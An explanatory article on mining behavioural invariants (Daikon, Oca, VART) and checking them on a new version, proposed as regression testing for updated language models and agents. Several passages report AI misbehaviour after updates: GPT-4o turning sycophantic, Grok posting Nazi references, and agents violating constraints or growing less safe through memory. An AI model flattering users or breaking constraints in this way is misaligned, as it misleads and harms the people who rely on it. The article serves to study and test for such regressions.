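# Mining behavioural invariants from one model version and checking them on the next

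## What are traces, invariants and regression tests?

Specification mining is a group of software engineering techniques that infer rules about a program's behaviour from records of its runs. Engineers use the rules as documentation, as input to proof tools, and as a check on the program's next release. They expect most rules that held in the version people use today (the base version) to hold in its replacement (the updated version), so a rule that no longer holds may reveal a fault that none of their tests covers. Most of this work concerns ordinary code. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, pose a similar problem, since their developers replace them several times a year and a new version sometimes behaves worse than the old one. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model sycophantic (OpenAI, *Expanding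 on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

### Traces and invariants

A trace is a record of one run. In *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (1999), Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues traced a program a few lines long that adds up the numbers in an array. They inserted extra code at three fixed places, called program points: the beginning, the top of the loop and the end. Whenever a run reached one of these points, the extra code wrote the value of every variable to a file. The trace of an AI agent (a language model that calls software tools to carry out a task) instead contains the messages, the tool calls and the tools' results.

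An invariant is a property that holds at a program point every time a run reaches it. In the array program, one invariant is that the final result equals the sum of the array's elements. Programmers seldom write invariants down, although plenty of code relies on them. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007) point out in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* that a programmer who doesn't know of an invariant can break it and so cause a bug in a distant part of the program.

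A single run can refute a property, but no number of runs can prove that it always holds. A set of traces therefore yields only likely invariants, which are properties that held in every recorded run but may not hold in general. The 1999 experiment used 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements each. Ernst and colleagues' tool, Daikon, recovered the sum property, but it also reported that the array's length lies between 7 and 13, which was true of those runs but has nothing to do with the program. When they drew the lengths from a wider distribution, Daikon instead reported that the length at the program's start was zero or more. The 2007 paper has a similar case, a stack (a list that a program adds to and removes from at one end) on which Daikon never saw a null, or empty, element because the test program had never put one there. An updated version that correctly stores nulls would violate this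 likely invariant, and somebody would have to work out that the program was not at fault.

Mining can also target the order in which programs make calls, which Ammons, Bodik and Larus set out to learn in *Mining Specifications* (2002). Their project page, *Specification Mining*, gives an example about sockets, the endpoints through which programs exchange data over a network. A program must bind a socket to an address, set it to listen, and accept a second socket from it before reading from that second socket. Their guiding maxim was "Common behavior is correct behavior". The miner takes something like a vote across the traces, so a few runs that break a rule don't remove it, whereas Daikon drops a candidate at the first counterexample. This difference matters a good deal for language models, whose answers to the same question can vary from run to run. Likely invariants and rules about order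 are both mined properties, generalised from examples. Gabel and Su note in *Testing Mined Specifications* that such generalisation is unsound and that miners commonly produce some false specifications.

### Regression tests and oracles

A regression test repeats something that worked before a change to check that it still works. For example, a shop might have a function that adds 20% tax to a price, and a test that calls it with 50 and expects 60. If someone later edits the function to exempt exports from tax and the same test returns 50, the edit has also removed the tax on domestic sales.

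The expected 60 is the test's oracle, meaning whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is correct. A formula can also serve as an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, gives the example of a program that squares numbers, where an oracle can accept any run whose output is the square of its input. Testers often have no formula and don't want to write out thousands of expected answers, so they use a partial oracle, which can decide correctness for only some inputs.

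The old version of a program makes a convenient partial oracle. A tester can run both versions of the tax function on 10,000 past orders and look only at the differences, without working out the right tax on any of them. Regression testing as a whole assumes that the previous version is a fair guide to existing functions, and Barr and colleagues set out how far the assumption reaches. Write $D_i$ for the oracle of version $i$. If an update only repairs faults, the desired behaviour stays the same and $D_i$ will do for version $i+1$ as well. If the requirements have changed, the new oracle is

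$$D_{i+1}(a) = \begin{cases} \Delta D(a) & \text{if } \Delta D \text{ covers } a \\ D_i(a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is a piece of observed behaviour and $\Delta D$ holds the verdicts that come with the new requirements. No trace of the old version contains $\Delta D$. A person has to supply it, or every deliberate change of behaviour will look like a fault.

Traces don't fully give us even $D_i$, because $D_i$ is what version $i$ should do and traces record only what it did. Ernst and colleagues encountered this problem while extending `replace`, a 563-line C program that substitutes text matching a pattern. One mined property contradicted their understanding of a loop, so they checked the runs behind it and found that an index had reached 101 and more in an array with room for 100 elements. The old program had been overrunning its array without any error message. Comparing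 versions couldn't have exposed this, because an updated version with the same overrun would have matched the old one. The programmers noticed because they had their own expectations of how the code should work. They excluded those runs, added their feature and mined again. Most of the invariants stayed the same, and some of the differences confirmed the edit, such as the new function moving an index forward by at least two where the function they had copied moved it by one.

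### What an update to an AI system can change

An AI product has several parts, and an update may replace any of them. The weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. The system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places before every conversation. Tools, such as a search engine or a payment service, let an agent act, and ordinary code connects all these parts. An agent's memory can change even without a release. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which agents became less safe after storing experience from harmless tasks.

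Changes outside a model's weights can do a lot of damage. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about its coding agent to three such changes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug in the caching code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, and a new line in the system prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the new line, but a broader set of evaluations, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Surrounding code can also affect safety. When the chatbot Grok posted Nazi references in July 2025, its developers blamed an update to upstream code, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

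A customer may not learn that an update has happened. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes how providers change weights, safety policies and serving systems behind the same programming interface. In the paper's small trial, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure, but with three to five runs per prompt, ordinary randomness could explain the result just as well.

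Unlike all of these, retraining doesn't produce a list of changes that engineers can use to choose which tests to rerun. When programmers edit code, version control lists the lines they changed, and an engineer can use that list to find the affected functions and the tests that cover them. OpenAI describes its updates as a round of training on example answers followed by reinforcement learning, in which the developer rates the model's responses and adjusts the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely. Engineers test many small adjustments to this process separately, then combine them in one updated model. No one picks out the weights responsible for, say, refusals and leaves them unchanged at any stage.

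Any weight may change between versions, but not all of them do. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage of training. Training on example answers left only 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning changed only about 5 to 30%. In one model with 8 billion weights, reinforcement learning changed about 1.5 billion, scattered over nearly all of the weight matrices, so even these sparser changes are nothing like a list of edited functions.

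Some researchers are trying to supply the missing list. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, draw the comparison with version control themselves. Their method, model diffing, compares the internal representations of two networks. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the scores that two versions give to each possible next word or word fragment. On models with deliberately implanted biases, their method found just over a third of the biases without targeted probing. That is a useful start for an auditor, but a poor basis for deciding which tests to skip. An outside customer usually has neither the internals nor the full scores, and has to judge the new version by its inputs and outputs.

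### Safety regressions, lost capabilities and intended changes

A safety regression is an unintended change after an update that makes harmful or forbidden behaviour possible or more frequent. Suppose that in every trace of the base version, a shop's refund agent calls an identity check before it pays, but the updated version skips the check. If retraining caused this by accident, it's a safety regression. If the shop now verifies customers at login and deliberately dropped the later check, it's an intended change, and the traces might look exactly the same in both cases. If the agent still checks identity but miscalculates refunds, it has lost a capability. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flip" for the simplest such loss, where the new model gets a question wrong that the old one answered correctly.

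These categories overlap. For example, code that fails a test for safe encoding is both bad code and a security hole. But the distinction determines what a tester should look for. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests after every change of model, prompt or documents, and looking for breaches such as weakened refusals while ignoring differences in wording. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the probability that two consecutive versions choose different kinds of outcome for the same request, such as answering, abstaining or authorising an action. A value above zero may reflect an improvement, so the measure only identifies requests to inspect. It also misses cases where both versions answer and only the content has got worse.

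Safety sometimes regresses from one model version to the next. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran older and newer models from nine product families through the same 40 scenarios, and in four families the newer model did worse. The gaps for Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9) were too large to be explained by sampling error, but the other two may be due to chance.

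### Two meanings of "model"

In machine learning, "model" means a neural network, but in model checking, a branch of formal verification, it means a formal description of a system, usually a finite-state machine. Such a machine is a set of states joined by labelled transitions, and it accepts some sequences of events and rejects others. The socket rule can be written as a small one, with states for "new", "bound" and "listening" and a transition for each call. Model checking automatically searches the machine for any execution that violates a stated property. The name comes from logic, where a structure is a model of a formula if the formula is true in it. A state machine mined from a chatbot's conversations is therefore a formal model of a neural network, and a proof about the machine applies to the chatbot only as far as the machine describes it correctly. Without a qualifier, "model" is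 best read as the neural network.

### Three tests for a mined property

Mining is attractive partly because language models have few written requirements. Chishti and colleagues complain that providers give their customers no behavioural specification to test against. OpenAI does publish a general specification, the Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update was released, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Properties mined from behaviour would at least be checkable by a computer. Whether they would help catch safety regressions depends on three things.

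The property has to be expressible. Expressing "the identity check comes before the payment" takes only two tool calls and their order. Expressing "the assistant doesn't flatter people" requires a grader, which is a language model or rule that labels each answer as flattering or not. The mined property then describes the grader's labels, including any that are wrong.

A test can detect a violation only if it occurs in some run of the updated version and the trace records it. For example, a rule about refunds can't fail in tests where no customer wants one. Randomness makes detection harder, because the same prompt can pass all its checks in one run and fail in another, as Chishti and colleagues found. If a model breaks a rule once in a thousand runs, a tester who tries five runs has about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing the violation.

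A violation also has to be informative. When an array of 20 elements breaks the "7 to 13" property, the engineer learns nothing about the program. Such a report is a false alarm, as is one caused by an intended change or by chance, and engineers who get too many false alarms will stop reading the reports. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argued early on that regression testing for language models needs a different notion of correctness from the one used for code, partly because outputs vary and small changes to a prompt can alter them.

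Daikon's sum property easily passes all three tests. We don't yet know how many properties of a chatbot or an agent pass them. We also don't know whether mining properties from one version's traces, then checking them on its retrained successor using only inputs and outputs, can reveal safety regressions that the developers' own tests miss.

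## How does Daikon infer invariants from execution traces?

Daikon found the sum property of the array program by elimination. It has a fixed list of statement forms, called templates, such as "x is constant" and "x is less than y". It fills in each template with every variable or combination of variables it can, starts by assuming that all these candidates are true, and discards any candidate as soon as a recorded run contradicts it. The remaining candidates are the likely invariants. Some are trivial or coincidental, so Daikon filters the list before a programmer sees it.

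### From traces to candidates

Daikon's program points are usually the entry and exit of every function. A sample consists of the values recorded on one visit to a program point. Samples at an exit also include the values from the matching entry, so Daikon can relate a function's inputs to its outputs.

Daikon then adds derived variables, which are expressions that might interest a programmer but aren't stored in any program variable. For an array of numbers, these include its length, its sum, and its smallest and largest elements. Daikon needed no separate template for the sum property because it treated the array's sum as another variable and found that it always equalled the result. Derived variables soon outnumber the original ones. In `replace`, the C program that two programmers extended with Daikon's help, Ernst and colleagues counted an average of 6 original and 65 derived variables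 at each program point.

The longer 2001 version of their paper lists the templates. The table shows the main ones, where x, y and z are variables and a, b and c are constants that Daikon calculates from the samples.

| Template | Form |
|---|---|
| Constant | x = a |
| Small set of values | x is one of a, b, c |
| Range | a ≤ x ≤ b |
| Remainder | x leaves remainder a when divided by b |
| Ordering | x < y, x ≤ y, x ≠ y |
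| Linear relation | y = ax + b, or z = ax + by + c |
| Library function | z = min(x, y) |
| Membership | x is an element of the array s |

The constants are easy to calculate. The relation z = ax + by + c has three unknown constants, so Daikon solves for them using three independent samples and checks the relation against every later one. By 2007, the list of properties Daikon checks had grown to 75 kinds.

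Properties with three variables make the number of candidates grow with the cube of the number of variables, but most false candidates fail within a few samples and cost almost nothing after that. Ernst and colleagues estimate the running time as

$$O\big((v^3 f + t\,s)\,p\big)$$

where $v$ is the number of variables at a program point, $f$ the short time it takes to refute a false candidate, $t$ the number of candidates that survive, $s$ the size of the test suite and $p$ the number of program points. Only the survivors have to go through the whole test suite.

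### A worked example

Suppose a shop has a function `payout(requested, balance)` that returns the smaller of the two amounts, so that customers can't withdraw more than their accounts hold. The shop's test suite calls the function six times.

| Call | requested | balance | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 35 | 80 | 35 |
| 3 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| 5 | 45 | 70 | 45 |
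| 6 | 25 | 30 | 25 |

The first call refutes `requested > balance`, and the second refutes `result = 20`. The first two calls fit a linear relation between the two inputs, balance = 2 × requested + 10, but in the third call the balance is 40 and the relation predicts 30. Several other candidates hold for all six calls. The last column shows how adding a seventh test, `payout(83, 60)`, which returns 60, would affect them.

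| Candidate | True of the function in general? | After the seventh call |
|---|---|---|
| result = min(requested, balance) | yes | survives |
| result ≤ balance | yes | survives |
| result = requested | no | refuted |
| requested < balance | no | refuted |
| requested is a multiple of 5 | no | refuted |
| balance is a multiple of 10 | no | survives |

In the first six tests, nobody asks for more than the balance, so a function that paid out whatever the customer requested would have produced the same trace. The seventh call distinguishes the two functions. The true rule, the `min` rule, also appears only after this call, because until then it followed from `result = requested` and `requested < balance` and added nothing. The claim that balances are multiples of 10 remains after seven calls and will stay until someone tests a balance like 47.

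This is overfitting, where some mined properties hold in the recorded runs but not for the program in general. Adding a call that violates a false property eliminates it, but a tester has to think of that call, and the list of remaining properties doesn't show which ones are false.

### Filtering the survivors

Daikon filters the properties that hold throughout the traces before reporting them. It drops properties that follow from others, so if x > y holds, it doesn't also report x ≥ y. Where possible it avoids testing these redundant properties, for example by treating variables that are always equal as one. Ernst and colleagues report that such shortcuts reduced the number of checks by 99%. Daikon can also drop comparisons between unrelated quantities, such as a temperature and the number of seconds since 1970, because they don't help programmers even when they always hold.

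The third filter is a statistical test for properties that may have held by luck. Suppose the values of a variable x lie in a range of r whole numbers that includes 0, and x is never 0 in any sample. If all r values are equally likely, a single sample avoids 0 with probability 1 − 1/r, and s independent samples all avoid it with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)^{s}$$

Daikon reports x ≠ 0 only if this number is below a limit, which Ernst and colleagues set at 0.01 in their experiments. They recommend a much smaller limit for real use, because a tool that checks millions of candidates at 0.01 could report thousands of coincidences.

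The array experiment shows how the test can go wrong. In the 1999 output that Ernst and colleagues published, the array's first element ranged from −99 to 96 and was never 0, so r = 196. At the start of the program, Daikon had 100 samples, for which the formula gives about 0.6, and it rightly reported nothing there. At the top of the loop, it had 1,107 samples, for which the formula gives about 0.003, so it reported that the first element is never 0. But those samples came from the same 100 arrays, each counted about 11 times as the loop repeated. Ernst and colleagues later changed Daikon to count an unchanged value only once, and the false reports disappeared.

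Each template has its own version of the test. For x < y, the current Daikon manual gives the confidence after n samples as

$$1-\frac{1}{2^{n}}$$

with a default threshold of 0.99. After the six `payout` calls, the confidence in `requested < balance` is 0.984, so Daikon would withhold it. If the seventh test were another customer asking for less than the balance, the confidence would rise to 0.992 and Daikon would report the property, which is still false. More tests of the same kind make a false property look better supported.

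The test guards against coincidence but not against biased inputs. If requests were arbitrary whole numbers, six multiples of 5 in a row would have a probability of 1 in 15,625, so it is more likely that the person who wrote the tests likes round numbers. The claim that array lengths lie between 7 and 13 passed the test for a similar reason. Daikon reports a range limit if the values close to it are about as common as expected and then stop abruptly, which is how lengths drawn evenly from 7 to 13 behave. Ernst and colleagues warn that the test's cutoff doesn't measure how likely a property is to hold for all inputs. It only helps to decide what is worth showing to a programmer.

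### The early experiments

Ernst and colleagues first tested Daikon on programs whose correct invariants had already been written down. They took the programs from two chapters of *The Science of Programming*, a textbook by David Gries that derives short programs from formal specifications. The programs did tasks such as searching, sorting and finding greatest common divisors, and the researchers ran them on tests they wrote themselves. Daikon reported every invariant that Gries had stated formally. It also reported that the variable n equals the array's length, which the sum program depends on and Gries had left out. This is good evidence that Daikon's templates cover the properties that matter in small numerical programs. It is weaker evidence about the overall quality of the reported invariants, since the researchers didn't count how many were useless.

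`replace` was a harder case because it had no comments or written invariants. The two programmers had to add a "one or more" operator to its pattern language, using Daikon's output from 100 of the program's 5,542 test cases. Besides the array overrun, the output helped them correct a mistaken assumption. They believed that the index `lj` was always less than the index `j`, but Daikon hadn't reported this, and a search of the traces found a case where `lj` was 100 and `j` was 1. Daikon also reported as a likely invariant that two functions had run equally often. Given the surrounding code, this meant that none of the 100 tests had taken a certain branch, so the invariant reflected a gap in the tests rather than a property of the program.

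Daikon reported dozens of invariants per program point, but only some of them helped. Ernst and colleagues concede that the programmers could have learned the same things through careful reading and ordinary debugging. The experiment had one pair of programmers and no comparison group, so it doesn't measure how much time Daikon saved or how many mistakes it prevented.

They also checked how many tests Daikon needs before its output settles, by comparing the invariants from random sets of 500 to 3,000 test cases. The output improved most between 500 and 1,000 tests. Many of the differences were trivial. For example, in a program whose arrays have 100 elements, an index ranged from 0 to 92 in 1,000 tests and from 0 to 99 in 3,000. Between 2,000 and 2,500 tests, only 2.5% of the two-variable properties differed. The invariants from 3,000 tests differed from the others by more than this trend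 would suggest, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

Ernst and colleagues also ran Daikon on 424 student programs written for an assignment on dividing pizzas fairly. They picked eight relevant invariants from the programs with perfect marks, then counted how many of them each program had. Programs with low marks tended to have fewer. The relationship was loose, partly because some students calculated a key value inside a print statement instead of storing it in a variable, where Daikon could have recorded it. Still, a missing invariant was some sign of a faulty program, and comparing two versions of a program relies on the same idea.

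### Oca: candidates from a language model

Daikon can express only properties that fit its templates, none of which relates more than three variables or calls a function from the program under study. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) replaces the templates with a language model in Oca, a tool for Java programs. For the entry and exit of each method (Java's term for a function), Oca prompts gpt-4.1-mini to propose up to five properties, written as Java expressions. The prompt contains the method's code, the available variables and an outline of the surrounding class. Oca filters out malformed and trivially true proposals, inserts the rest into the program as checks, and runs the project's existing tests. It discards any candidate that is false or causes an error even once, much as Daikon discards a candidate that a recorded sample contradicts.

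Arvan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a method from Spring, a widely used Java framework. The method converts a collection of objects into a single value of a requested type. If the collection already fits that type, the method returns it unchanged. Oca reported this rule, while Daikon reported only that the method leaves one field unchanged.

Unlike Daikon's simple comparisons, a proposed check that can run any code might alter the program's data or never finish. When a previously passing test fails, Oca reruns it with different subsets of the checks to find the ones responsible, then disables them. It also stops runs that hang. Oca doesn't detect a check that changes something no test covers.

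A language model can overfit too. When the researchers added recorded arguments and return values to the prompt, some of the model's proposals merely repeated the ranges and states in those examples. They settled on a prompt without the examples.

To count false positives, Arvan and colleagues took 50 surviving properties from each tool, spread over 19 methods in six large projects. One author rewrote Daikon's properties as Java expressions and removed all labels. Two others independently judged whether each property followed from the code and the programmer's expressed intent, or had survived only because no test refuted it. They agreed on 89 of the 100, and a third author settled the rest. Oca had 9 false positives (18%) and Daikon had 38 (76%). The blinding can't have been perfect, because 28% of Oca's properties call one of the project's own methods and Daikon's never do. Reviewers who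 knew both tools could have recognised those properties, but the gap of 58 percentage points is too wide for that alone to explain.

Daikon's 76% contrasts with an older result. Ernst and colleagues wrote in 2007 that an automatic checker had proved over 95% of Daikon's properties in an experiment on Java programs. The two studies used different programs, tests and standards of judgement, so neither number is a general error rate for Daikon. A team mining its own software would have to measure the rate for that software.

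The second comparison used real bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of Java bugs that includes the code before and after each fix and the tests that reveal the bug. Arvan and colleagues took the five latest bugs from each of five projects. They mined properties from the buggy version without the revealing tests, then ran those tests and noted which properties were violated. A bug counted as exposed if at least one violated property held throughout the fixed version's tests. Oca exposed 9 of the 25 bugs and Daikon 4. Most of the difference comes from one project, Collections, where Oca exposed 5 bugs and Daikon 1. In the other four projects combined, Oca exposed 4 and Daikon 3, which is no real evidence that either tool is better. Both tools were also given the revealing inputs, and finding such inputs may be the hardest part in practice.

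One of the bugs shows how a false property can be useful. A statistics method returns a sum of squared errors, which should never be negative, and both tools mined "the result is at least 0" from the tests. On the input that reveals the bug, rounding made the result about −7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The property was false of the program and survived only because the tests had missed the bug, but it exposed the bug because it matched what the programmers had intended.

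Across 11 projects, Oca took 566 minutes and 27 gigabytes of disk space, while Daikon took 2,817 minutes and 827 gigabytes. Oca's language model also cost about $55. Daikon was faster on four projects, and Netty alone accounts for more than half of its total time. However, Daikon's total would have been even larger if the researchers hadn't used sampled traces for three projects where full tracing or analysis failed. Netty's full trace filled 2.3 terabytes before Daikon crashed on it.

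Oca's advantage depends on source code that a language model can read. A retrained chatbot's weights aren't readable in this way, so candidate invariants for its behaviour would have to come from somewhere else.

### Mining the order of events

Daikon's templates relate values recorded at the same program point, so rules about the order of calls need a different kind of miner. Some tools look for simple ordering rules. Perracotta, for example, searches for variations on a pattern in which one event must follow another. Other tools build a whole finite-state machine, as Ammons and colleagues did with the socket calls.

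Their miner first links calls that share a value. If `socket` returns the number 7 and `bind` later receives 7, the two calls concern the same socket. The miner then cuts the trace into small groups of linked calls and replaces the numbers with standard names, so that the histories of different sockets can be compared. This step also makes some traces simpler to describe. When a program allocates n blocks of memory and later frees all n, the history of any single block is just "allocate, free". No finite-state machine can capture the pattern of the whole trace for every n, because it would have to count without limit.

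A standard learning algorithm turns these groups into a state machine whose transitions are weighted by how often the traces use them. The miner then deletes the rarely used transitions to filter out the occasional buggy run. In preliminary trials, Ammons and colleagues learned correct protocols and found serious bugs.

Both families of miners learn only from examples of what programs did, with no examples labelled as forbidden. E. Mark Gold studied this kind of learning in the 1960s. In his setting, a learner receives correct sequences one at a time, in an order that eventually includes every correct sequence. After each one, it guesses a finite-state machine that describes the whole set. It succeeds if at some point its guess is right and never changes again. Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every set of sequences that a finite-state machine can describe.

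A small example illustrates the proof. Suppose programs may open a file, read it some number of times and close it. Let $L_k$ be the set of sequences with at most $k$ reads, and $L_\infty$ the set with any number of reads. We first show the learner only sequences from $L_1$, repeatedly, until it guesses $L_1$. We then include sequences with two reads until it guesses $L_2$, then three, and so on. If the learner never guesses $L_k$ at some stage $k$, it has failed to learn $L_k$. If it passes every stage, it has received every sequence in $L_\infty$ but changed its guess infinitely often, so it has failed to learn $L_\infty$. A learner that guesses $L_\infty$ from the start fails if the true limit is, say, three reads, because every correct sequence also fits $L_\infty$ and no example will correct the guess.

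Daikon avoids endless revision for most of its templates. Its list of candidates is finite and a discarded candidate never returns, so the list must eventually stop changing, although ranges can keep widening. But Daikon can find only invariants that its templates can express, and nobody can tell from the traces whether the list has stopped changing.

Ordinary runs don't include the labelled examples of wrong sequences that would remove Gold's obstacle. Ammons and colleagues instead assume that common behaviour is correct, and look for a machine that produces sequences with roughly the right frequencies. Even this weaker problem has no efficient general solution under reasonable measures of closeness. An efficient method exists for a restricted class of machines without loops, but real protocols often contain loops, such as repeated reads. They therefore chose an algorithm that tends to produce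 compact machines in practice, without any guarantee of accuracy, and rely on a person to inspect the result before it is used to look for bugs.

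## How are mined invariants used to check a software upgrade?

The simplest way to check an upgrade with mined properties is to run the updated version and report every property that fails. Many of these reports will be false alarms, caused by overfitted properties or by intended changes. Pastore, Mariani and colleagues (2014), in *Verification-Aided Regression Testing*, designed a method called VART that tries to remove both kinds before it reports anything. It works on C programs in four steps:

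1. Run the base version's tests and let Daikon mine properties at program points near the changed code.
2. Check each property against the base version's source code with a model checker, and keep only the properties that it confirms.
3. Run the updated version's tests, and drop every property that a passing test violates.
4. Check the remaining properties against the updated version's source code, and report each violation together with an execution that causes it.

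The properties come from the tests, but the model checker examines executions that no test contains, so VART can find a fault even when the updated version passes all its tests. The surviving properties serve as the oracle, so nobody has to write one.

### Bounded model checking

VART uses bounded model checking, which translates a program and a property into a logical formula that is true only for executions that violate the property. A SAT solver then searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds them, the checker converts them into a counterexample, which lists the inputs and steps of a failing run. If no such values exist, no execution that the formula covers violates the property.

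Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig demonstrate this in *CBMC* (2023) with a function that returns the absolute value of a 32-bit integer. The function reverses the sign of negative numbers, which works for all of them except −2,147,483,648, because the largest 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647. A random test would hit that input about once in 4.3 billion attempts. CBMC, one of the two checkers that VART can use, found it as a counterexample, and its solver took about 4 milliseconds.

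Loops complicate matters, because a formula has a fixed length and a loop may repeat any number of times. The checker therefore replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, as the CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* shows for a bound of five. Let $k$ be the bound and $r(e)$ the largest number of times that any loop repeats in an execution $e$. A property $p$ passes the check if

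$$r(e) \le k \;\Rightarrow\; p \text{ holds throughout } e, \quad \text{for every execution } e$$

The check covers every possible input, but only for runs in which no loop repeats more than $k$ times. In an example from Kroening and colleagues, a program locks and unlocks a resource, and CBMC finds its bug when $k$ is two but not when $k$ is one.

The result is a full proof if no execution can exceed the bound. A checker can test this by adding an "unwinding assertion" after the last copy of the loop body, which fails if the loop could continue. This is easy for loops of fixed length, such as those in code for the encryption standard ML-KEM, which go through exactly 256 coefficients (*Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs*, 2026). When the bound doesn't cover all executions, some tools don't report the program as correct. CPAchecker, for instance, reports "unknown"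 (*Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0*, 2024).

In VART, "verified" has a looser meaning and covers any property that holds up to the bound, which was 5 in most of its experiments. An example in a later description of the tool, *VART* (Pastore and Mariani, 2017), shows how much this can matter. A function counts the available products in a shop, and the highest count in the tests is 25. Daikon may then report that the count never exceeds 25, which Pastore and Mariani present as the sort of overfitted property that the model checker removes. But the function adds at most 1 each time its loop repeats, so the count can't exceed 5 within five repetitions, and a check with VART's default bound would confirm the false property.

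This mistake would probably do no harm, because VART applies the same bound to the updated version, where the property would usually hold too. Pastore and Mariani say that false properties the bounded check failed to rule out never affected the reports in their experiments. The more serious limitation is that VART can't find a fault that needs six repetitions to appear.

A property can get three other verdicts. It is "false" if the checker found a counterexample, "unreachable" if no execution reaches the program point, and "unknown" if the checker ran out of time or memory. VART discards properties with any of these verdicts on the base version. On the updated version, it reports false and unreachable properties, since code that has become unreachable may be a sign of a fault.

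### The shop example

Pastore and colleagues illustrate the method with a small shop program. The function `isAvailable` returns 1 if a product is in stock and 0 if it isn't. `availableProducts` calls it for each product in a list, stores the result in `avail`, and adds it to `total`, which ends up as the number of products in stock.

The upgrade makes `isAvailable` return −1 for products that are no longer in the catalogue. The developers don't adjust `availableProducts`, so it now subtracts 1 for each of these products. If a list has three products in stock and one outside the catalogue, the total is 2 instead of 3. If the list has only the product outside the catalogue, the total is −1. The developers add one test, which creates a MacBook outside the catalogue and checks that `isAvailable` returns −1. The updated version passes this test and all the old ones.

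The table follows four of the mined properties through VART's checks.

| Mined property | Model check on base version | Passing tests of updated version | Model check on updated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| the product list is never empty | fails, dropped | | |
| `isAvailable` returns 0 or 1 | holds | violated, dropped | |
| `avail` is 0 or 1 | holds | not violated | fails, reported |
| `total` ≥ 0 | holds | not violated | fails, reported |

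Daikon mined the property about the list only because no test had used an empty list. In the base version, `isAvailable` does always return 0 or 1, but the new test violates this property and passes, so VART treats the violation as an intended change. The properties of `avail` and `total` remain because that test never calls `availableProducts`. The model checker then constructs a list with a product that isn't in the catalogue and shows how the total becomes negative.

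Of the two reported violations, only that of `total` ≥ 0 indicates a fault. Pastore and colleagues suggest leaving `total` unchanged when `isAvailable` returns −1 for a product. After that fix, `avail` could still correctly be −1, and VART would report it again until someone wrote a test that passes such a product to `availableProducts`. The report is useful because it points directly to the faulty line, but a person has to read it to tell the fault from the intended change.

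VART also gives up some true properties to avoid false alarms. The model checker starts from the functions that call the changed code, not from the beginning of the program, and allows those functions to receive any arguments. It therefore rejects properties that hold only because the rest of the program never passes certain values. It also assumes that library functions may change their arguments in any way.

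### Does VART find faults that tests miss?

In one of two studies, Pastore and colleagues inserted each of 11 known faults from a public repository into a real upgrade of Grep, a program that searches files for text matching a pattern. They repeated the analysis with three test suites to see how test quality affects VART. Each suite covered a different share of the branches (the alternative paths at each decision) in the changed functions.

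| Test suite | Faults found by tests | Faults found with VART | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 20% of the changed functions' branches | 3 | 5 | 22 hours |
| at least 50% | 7 | 8 | 8.5 hours |
| as many as Grep's full suite of 817 tests | 10 | 10 | 4 hours |

VART raised no false alarms here, but it discarded 97% of the mined properties on average. Across the three suites, the tests missed a fault 13 times, and VART caught it in 3 of those cases. Extending the weakest suite to 50% coverage revealed four more faults, while adding VART to it revealed only two. Weak suites also made VART slower, up to 60 hours, because Daikon inferred more false properties from them, which the model checker had to reject.

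The Grep study included only faults that the full test suite can reveal, so it couldn't show whether VART adds anything to thorough tests. For the other study, the researchers collected six faults that the available tests had missed. One was in the controller of a robotic arm for maintenance in experimental nuclear reactors. Three were in a function by the engineering company ABB that detects spikes in power networks. The other two were in Grep and in Sort, a standard tool that sorts lines of text.

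| Program | Properties mined | Checked on updated version | Violations caused by the fault | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic arm | 1,045 | 658 | 15 | 0 | under 1 hour |
| ABB, fault 1 | 3,278 | 163 | 57 | 1 | under 1 hour |
| ABB, fault 2 | 3,278 | 163 | 57 | 1 | under 1 hour |
| ABB, fault 3 | 3,278 | 163 | 0 | 1 | under 1 hour |
| Sort | 356 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 hours |
| Grep | 3,303 | 51 | 3 | 0 | 36 hours |

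VART found five of the six faults. In the robotic arm, the updated version set a speed limit to the wrong initial value, so the joints could move faster than the permitted maximum. Two of the violated properties were that the limit equals this maximum and that a joint's speed doesn't exceed it. In Sort, one function passed a wrong code to the error routine, and VART reported that the code was no longer always 0 or 2. Only two of Sort's 356 mined properties had survived until the last check, and one of them exposed the fault. The 57 violations in each of two ABB cases concern only six variables at two places in the source code.

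The fault that VART missed affected how the ABB function handles errors. None of the 1,600 tests used erroneous input, so the error-handling code never ran and Daikon could not mine any invariants about it. The model checker could not fill this gap because it only confirms or rejects the properties that Daikon mines.

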